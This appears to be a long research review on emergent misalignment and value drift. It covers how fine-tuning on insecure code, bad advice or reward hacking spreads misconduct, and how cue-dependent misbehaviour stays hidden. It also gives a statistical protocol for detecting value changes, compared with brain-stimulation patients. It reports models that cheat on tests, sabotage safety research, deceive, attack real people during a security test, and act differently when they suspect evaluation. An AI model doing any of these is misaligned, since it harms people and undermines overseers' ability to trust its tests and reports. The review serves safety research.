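Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the most careful attempt to separate misalignment from damage. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of some misconduct before training and r′ the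 rate afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 60% to 80% gives Δ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for four of the models.

| Model | Average Δ | Δ for deception | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 points |
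| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 points |

The control models hardly changed. Ministral's score may partly reflect damage, since it also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests. But Gemma-4-31B became more deceptive while staying coherent and keeping its abilities. Before training, the models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of these prompts, so a Δ of 0.425 is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 points. That seems to be a real change in conduct, but only in one respect.

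The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may have a technical cause. Domingues and colleagues trained small sets of added weights, and because of this model's unusual design, those weights could modify only parts of many of its layers. They also trained each model only once per dataset, so repeated runs might rank the models differently. Size didn't predict susceptibility, although the first experiments had suggested that larger models were more vulnerable.

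A single overall rate can also hide what changed. On the original eight questions, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers on average in these eight models, yet discrimination rose with a Δ of 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. This variety is hard to reconcile with the idea that training strengthens a single evil character. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar. Models trained on code talked more about control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful recommendations, and they think several features are involved.

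Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general character more firmly. They argue that the harmful behavior spreads to questions that resemble the training examples, as any learned behavior would. They measured the distance between the original model's activations on each test question and its average activations on the training prompts. The trained models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the questions before correlating them and reported the layer that gave the best result. Both choices make the relation look stronger than it is for single questions. Still, the same calculation on the models before the harmful training gave only −0.07.

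Li and colleagues found that the format of the training data also affected misalignment. They rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, the code versions were about half as effective at causing misalignment as the advice versions. They also took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction cut them to 1.3%.

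They also compared the trained models with models that they had only told to be evil. The instructed models gave more evil answers, but these showed no consistent relation to distance from the training examples. This is good evidence that training does something different from telling a model to play a part. It doesn't refute the persona account, because a persona might be stronger in some contexts than in others, depending on how far they are from those examples. Their account is better at predicting which questions will get malicious answers, but the persona account is better at explaining why the answers are malicious, when the examples would also have fitted a narrower lesson about careless code.

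*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a third account, which addresses that last point differently. On this account, general misalignment is a more stable solution than a narrow one and fits the examples better, so training tends to reach it first. This account and the persona account could both be true, since a character the model already represents would be an easy solution to reach.

### When a model learns to cheat

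Nobody deliberately trains a commercial model to write insecure code, but developers do reward models during training for passing tests, and models sometimes learn to pass without doing the task. This is called reward hacking. For example, a program that should sort a list might contain only the expected answers to the test cases.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic used reinforcement learning to reward models for passing tests in coding environments where they could cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage research on AI safety. The setting was more realistic than a dataset of deliberately flawed code, but not entirely natural, because Anthropic gave the models hints about how to cheat.

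The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misconduct didn't spread. Like the legitimate-purpose control, this works by changing what the behaviour implies about the model while leaving the behaviour itself alone.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They then scored the models on simulated situations, including one where the model could frame a colleague to increase its own influence. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. With the inoculation prompt, models scored much like those that had never cheated. However, they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

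They also tried to give the model the reassuring belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and kept this view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. An engineer who asked this model about cheating would have got the answer she hoped for, but that answer would not have helped her predict how the model's conduct would change.

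Training a model to cheat doesn't always affect its other conduct so widely. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine supervision. But models can easily learn to cheat by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that if 1% of the examples in ordinary fine-tuning showed cheating, it could resurface when reinforcement learning began and then spread beyond the original kind of task.

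### Misconduct that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that diluting a few bad training examples with many good ones can hide the misalignment that the bad ones cause. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

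Insecure code behaved similarly, and so did the supposed cures.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

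In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python code. In the second row, ordinary training afterwards removed most of the hidden misconduct as well as the visible kind, so the quick reversal that Wang and colleagues reported was mostly real. Inoculation can also leave behind cues for misconduct. A GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers when told to be a truth-seeking AI.

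In those experiments the bad examples would have misaligned the model even without dilution. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that bad examples that do little by themselves can become harmful when mixed with good ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of cheating on small tasks, all under an inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When they replaced four fifths of the cheating examples with honest answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, leaving about 194 examples of cheating, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt it stayed at 4.5%.

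In their explanation, when every training example contains both the task and the prompt, training mostly ties the bad behaviour to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Adding honest examples of the same task without the prompt ties the behaviour to the prompt instead, because the task now also appears with good behaviour. This also explains why the honest examples have to be similar to the bad ones. When Clarke and colleagues used school mathematics problems instead, the rate was 6.0%.

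They tested only small models, on data they had built for the purpose, and they reported the highest rate from each of these runs. A simple mathematical version of their explanation reproduces the general pattern but doesn't account for some other experiments, in which many bad examples produced the effect without any good ones. Even so, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could find it harmless and then create a problem by mixing it with the rest of the training data.

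These cues make it difficult to say what the models value. A model that is considerate except on the subject of fishing has neither a stable concern for people nor a stable wish to harm them. The original insecure-code model is a stronger example of changed values, because it gave malicious answers on many subjects without any cue. But only a minority of its answers were malicious, and it could answer the same question decently one time and viciously the next. GPT-4o had been much more consistent before the training. There is therefore better evidence that the model lost a stable disposition to treat people decently than that it gained an equally stable one to harm them.

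## How a change of values could be detected

To find a change of values that shows only in some situations, an investigator has to start work before the edit. A language model that gives decent answers until someone mentions fishing would pass most tests of its values. A patient who has become contemptuous of his wife but is charming to his neurologist might also pass most tests.

### A test protocol, step by step

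Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease is about to have deep brain stimulation (DBS), and an engineer is about to fine-tune a language model. An investigator wants to know whether either edit will change the man's or the model's values.

The investigator begins by recording what the man and the model each value now, and how each weighs those values when they conflict. A questionnaire about how kind the man is won't be enough. An interviewer could ask why he visits an old friend every Sunday, what would make him miss a visit and what he has already given up to keep going. His wife could answer the same questions about him, much as care partners rated the patients in Cleveland. The investigator saves a copy of the model's weights so she can put new questions to the original at any time. She also writes down in advance which results would count as a change of values, because if she decides afterwards,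 she will almost certainly find an apparent change somewhere among hundreds of answers.

Whether a study finds a change can depend on the instrument it uses. Ineichen and colleagues describe a retrospective study of DBS patients in which personality improved in 35% and worsened in another 35%. The same research group found no change in personality in a second study that used a different questionnaire. Investigators should also count how many individuals changed in each direction, as well as calculating the average, because improvements and declines like those in the first study would roughly cancel in an average.

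Next she chooses questions, most of them on subjects unrelated to the edit's target. She can't rely on common sense to choose them, because Ong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 between how similar two behaviours' written descriptions are and how much steering one affects the other. Their forecast from the model's activations is somewhat more accurate and could suggest what to test first, but the questions still need to cover many subjects. When Pope and colleagues secretly told a model to play a character, the character could be identified from an average of 65% of the unrelated topics they tried. An investigator who tested only one unrelated topic would have missed even this blatant change about a third of the time.

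That experiment is also a useful check on the test itself. Before trusting a test that finds no change, the investigator should make a change on purpose and see whether the test detects it.

She then tests the unedited mind twice, because people give different answers on different days and a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If the unedited model gives different answers in the two tests on 6% of the questions, a 7% difference after the edit is very little evidence that its values changed. The patient's two tests should be as far apart as the tests before and after surgery will be, since people change more in a year than in a week.

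A sham edit shows what the editing procedure does by itself. With the model, the engineer can fine-tune other copies for just as long on harmless examples of the same form. If she makes 19 sham edits and one real edit, and the real one is no different from the others, it will produce the largest change only one time in 20. With the patient, doctors can implant the electrodes but leave the current off for some weeks, without telling him when it will start. This controls for the surgery and for his hopes, provided that they don't change his medication.

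If an edit causes a change, a stronger edit will usually cause more of it. The engineer can therefore train copies of the model on 100, 1,000 and 6,000 examples, and the doctors can raise the current in small steps, one contact at a time. If the change grows steadily as the edit gets stronger, that is good evidence that the edit is responsible. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the edit isn't responsible, because some effects appear only above a threshold, and steering sometimes weakened refusal whichever direction the engineer chose.

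Reversing the edit shows whether the change depends on it. Switching off a patient's stimulation can do this, but only for effects that don't outlast the current, so the investigator should keep testing for as long as the patient can safely go without stimulation. Loading a copy of the model saved before the edit tests nothing, because that copy was never changed. A more informative test is to retrain the edited model only on the behaviour the edit targeted and check whether its other behaviour also returns. For example, training a misaligned model on examples of secure code also made its answers on other subjects decent again.

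Finally, whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version gave them. Pope and colleagues did their blind comparison with language models, at a cost of about nine cents for each difference they proposed and tested. A judge may still recognise the edited model by its pet phrases or the layout of its answers, so it helps to put all the answers into one format before scoring. A psychologist can score typed interviews with the patient after a colleague has removed every mention of symptoms and surgery. The patient's wife will know about the operation, but she doesn't need to be told which setting the stimulator is on that week.

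| Step | Patient | Model that the investigator can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Record values beforehand | Yes, though illness and drugs may already have affected them | Yes, and the original remains available |
| Ask about matters outside the target | Perhaps a few hundred questions | Many thousands |
| Test the unedited mind twice | Yes, but he may remember his answers | Yes, with no memory of the first test |
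| Sham edit | A period without current | As many as she likes |
| Vary the strength | Within safe limits | Freely, even at harmful strengths |
| Reverse the edit | The current, but not the surgery or lasting effects | Yes |
| Use blind judges | Partly | Yes |
| Run edited and unedited versions side by side | No | Yes |

The last row matters most. The patient gets older between his two tests, his disease progresses and his doctors probably cut his medication, whereas the two copies of the model differ only in the edit. An outsider who can reach a model only through a company's website can't compare two such copies, and is in much the same position as the patient's doctor.

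### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose the investigator does all this and finds no significant difference. She can't yet conclude that the values stayed the same, because a weak test will usually miss a change even if there was one. "No significant difference" means only that chance could explain the results, and in a small study chance can explain even large differences. If one patient in ten loses interest in his friends after an operation, a study of 20 patients has about a one in eight chance of including no such patient.

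Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The investigator first fixes the largest change she is willing to tolerate, m. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the true change, d, is zero, and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as m, in one direction or the other. She can call the two versions equivalent only if the evidence rules out both

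d ≤ −m and d ≥ m.

If she accepts a 5% risk of error for each test, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −m and m. The method comes from pharmacology, where researchers need to show that two preparations of a drug deliver nearly the same amount to the body. Schuirmann (1987) gave the classic account in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*.

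For example, suppose that a model with a sham edit disagrees with the original on 70 of 1,000 questions, and the model with the real edit disagrees on 80 of another 1,000. The real edit seems to add one percentage point of disagreement, and the 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 2.9. An ordinary test finds no significant difference. If the investigator can tolerate a change of 3 points, the edit just passes the equivalence test. If she can tolerate only 2, it fails, and she needs to ask more questions. With 10,000 questions for each model and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.6 points. The edit would then pass even at the 2-point limit, although it clearly changes something.

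She has to set the limit before she sees the results, or she will be tempted to choose one that the edit stays within. She will also need different limits for different values. Few people would mind if a model made jokes 2 percentage points more often, but most would mind if it helped forge prescriptions 2 points more often.

For changes as serious as that, she may want to find none at all. Suppose that she asks 300 independent questions and no answer has changed. If the edit changes a proportion p of answers, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution of

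(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is p = 0.0099, or about 1%. So after a perfect result on 300 questions, the edit may still be changing one answer in a hundred. If the model answers a million requests a day, that is 10,000 changed answers. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of questions, so it takes about 3,000 questions to bring it down to one in a thousand. With patients, such numbers are mostly out of reach. Even if none of the 49 patients in Cleveland had reported losing a valued characteristic, the true rate could have been as high as 6%.

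The limit is usually worse than this, because test questions are rarely independent. If the 300 questions are ten questions in 30 wordings each, and the model treats all the wordings alike, she has only ten independent results, and the limit is 26%. Measuring many traits doesn't solve the problem. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours but estimated that the side effects varied in only about five independent ways.

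The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every change. If it notices only half, the limit doubles to 2%. The result applies only to the kind of question she asked, so three hundred questions about road trips would not show whether a model misbehaves when the trip involves fishing. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the choice of prompts and may miss failures that are rare or that appear only when someone tries to provoke them.

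### Stated values and costly choices

An edit could halve the weight that a mind gives to honesty without changing its answer when asked whether honesty matters, because saying yes requires no sacrifice. The investigator therefore also needs to see what the mind gives up for the things it says it values.

She can measure how much the patient values something by finding the sum for which he would give it up. Suppose someone offers him paid work on Sundays, when he normally visits his friend. Before surgery he turns down €100 and accepts €150. Six months after surgery he accepts €60. He may value the visits less, or he may need the money more. She can find out by testing other trades. If he has also become more willing to give up a visit for an afternoon's fishing or a rest, he probably values the visits less. If he would now give up fishing for a smaller sum too, the change probably has more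 to do with money.

The choices must have real consequences, because hypothetical choices are only more statements. The team in Düsseldorf that studied patients' impatience paid out one of each patient's choices at random, and that would work here too. But an experiment can't ethically put a patient's marriage or savings at stake, so experiments can only measure small sacrifices. For large ones, the investigator has to look at what the patient does with his time and money.

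It is less clear what a language model could sacrifice, since it has no money or free time to give up. A researcher can instead set two of its aims against each other. She might give it a task that it can finish only by deceiving someone, then vary how important the task seems. The point at which the model starts to deceive indicates how much weight it gives to honesty compared with finishing the task.

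A model can say that an action would harm people and still take it. During a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

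Although the incident didn't involve an edit, and so isn't a case of value drift, it shows that an investigator who asked only direct questions before and after an edit might get the right answer both times and learn little about how the model would act. She also couldn't be sure that the attack was a failure of values. The model may give little weight to harm, or it may have failed to apply its knowledge while doing the task, much as the Californian patient did things that he objected to.

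### Looking inside the network

An investigator who has a model's weights can also compare its activations before and after an edit. This may reveal a change that did not appear in the model's answers to her questions.

Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues made them for traits including malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. The method is close to the one for making a steering direction. If v is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the shift that an edit causes in the trait is

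shift = (average h after − average h before)·v,

where h is the activation. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that models that shifted further along a direction during fine-tuning also tended to show more of the trait in their answers.

Persona vectors detect drift only in traits that investigators chose to look for. Suppose an edit moves the average activation by (0.5, 2) and the direction for malice is (1, 0). The measured shift in malice is 0.5. The larger movement, of 2, is at right angles to that direction, so the measurement misses it. That movement could be a loss of concern for animals or only a tendency to write longer sentences. The measurement also misses a trait that appears only after a cue, unless the investigator's text includes that cue. Like a steering direction, a persona vector can also pick up quirks of style that accompany the trait.

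Researchers can compare activations directly without naming the trait. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first five words or word fragments. They used a program to find words that correspond to this difference, and steered the fine-tuned model with it to exaggerate the effects of the training.

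One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training examples that contained only lists of numbers. The words the method produced for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers exaggerated the difference that training had made and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee. The method had therefore detected a preference that nobody could have found by reading the training examples. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an automated investigator given the method's results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

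However, the difference often reveals the subject of the training more clearly than its effect on values. One model trained on risky financial advice also misbehaved more generally, but the words for its difference were "stocks", "options" and "investments", which would fit a responsible financial adviser too. The trace also mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. They suspect that the trace is a kind of overfitting that happens when all the examples share one theme. Mixing good examples with bad ones can also hide misconduct from the usual questions, so the comparison may work worst when those questions fail too. Screening the training data beforehand is no substitute, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

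A more detailed comparison examines a network one neuron (a single unit within a layer) at a time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. They also tested methods of training models to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only asked those models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. An edit could presumably hide a disposition in the same way.

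Another approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation h into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close as possible to h, so the description has to contain much of the information in h.

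In principle, this could distinguish a change of values from a loss of ability. If an edited model starts helping with forged prescriptions, the descriptions may show whether it still recognises the forgery and the danger to patients.

Training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so a false or garbled one can be rewarded if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings by other methods. But a translator trained on the original model might describe the edited model's activations wrongly. If the investigator trains a new translator for the edited model, she can't easily tell whether a new description reflects a change in the model or in the translator.

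*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that translation into text is proving practical and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator who gets a worrying description therefore has good reason to run more tests, but a reassuring description isn't a good reason to stop testing.

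### When the mind suspects a test

All the tests of conduct assume that the edited mind behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. People often behave differently when tested, and recent language models often notice that they are in a test. When UK AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

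A model can consider that it might be being tested without behaving differently as a result. cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and argues that Anthropic has published little about the effect on behaviour. The company did report that in 43% of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But as cheema points out, these figures don't show how the choices changed or by how much.

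A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse than it otherwise would, so a test can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real.

Comparing the model before and after the edit doesn't remove the problem, because the edit may affect how readily the model suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't.

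| Model | How often it suspects a test | Misconduct when suspicious | Misconduct when not | Rate the investigator measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |
| After edit A | 96% | 2% | 10% | 2.3% |
| After edit B | 96% | 2% | 20% | 2.7% |

Edit A has only made the model better at detecting tests, but misconduct appears to have fallen by more than half. Edit B also looks like an improvement, although it has doubled misconduct when the model judges that it is not being monitored. The investigator would need about 24,000 answers from each edited model to tell the two edits apart with reasonable confidence. A sham edit wouldn't help much unless it happened to make the model as likely to suspect a test as the real edit did.

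Apollo Research tests models for dangerous tendencies. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo found so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying requests that real users have already sent. This works well for single answers, but less well for an agent that acts over several hours, because someone has to build a convincing simulated environment for it to act in.

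The investigator can also directly measure how the model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior. She gives it the same request in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and compares how it behaves. If the difference is larger after the edit, the model's behavior has come to depend more on whether it thinks someone is watching, which is worth knowing even if its average behavior hasn't changed. This only works if the model takes the second form to be a real request.

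Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a fairly good way to find out whether it suspected a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Translating activations into text can partly make up for this. Anthropic used the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. An investigator could then count only the conversations in which she finds no sign of suspicion, or steer the model away from suspicion before testing it. But those conversations may not be typical, and steering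 is another edit with its own side effects.

The 25 experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave still provide meaningful evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated. That seems right, particularly when the model had bad reasons for thinking so, because it could make the same mistake in real use. Good conduct from a model that suspects it is being tested is harder to interpret, since it would behave well whether or not the edit had changed its values.

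Patients also know when they are being tested, and some have a reason to hide changes. A man who fears that his depression will return may tell his doctor that all is well so that the doctor won't turn down the stimulation. But most of his life takes place outside the clinic, among people who aren't testing him and who knew him before the operation. With his consent, the investigator can ask them what he is like at home and use bank statements to compare his spending before and after surgery.
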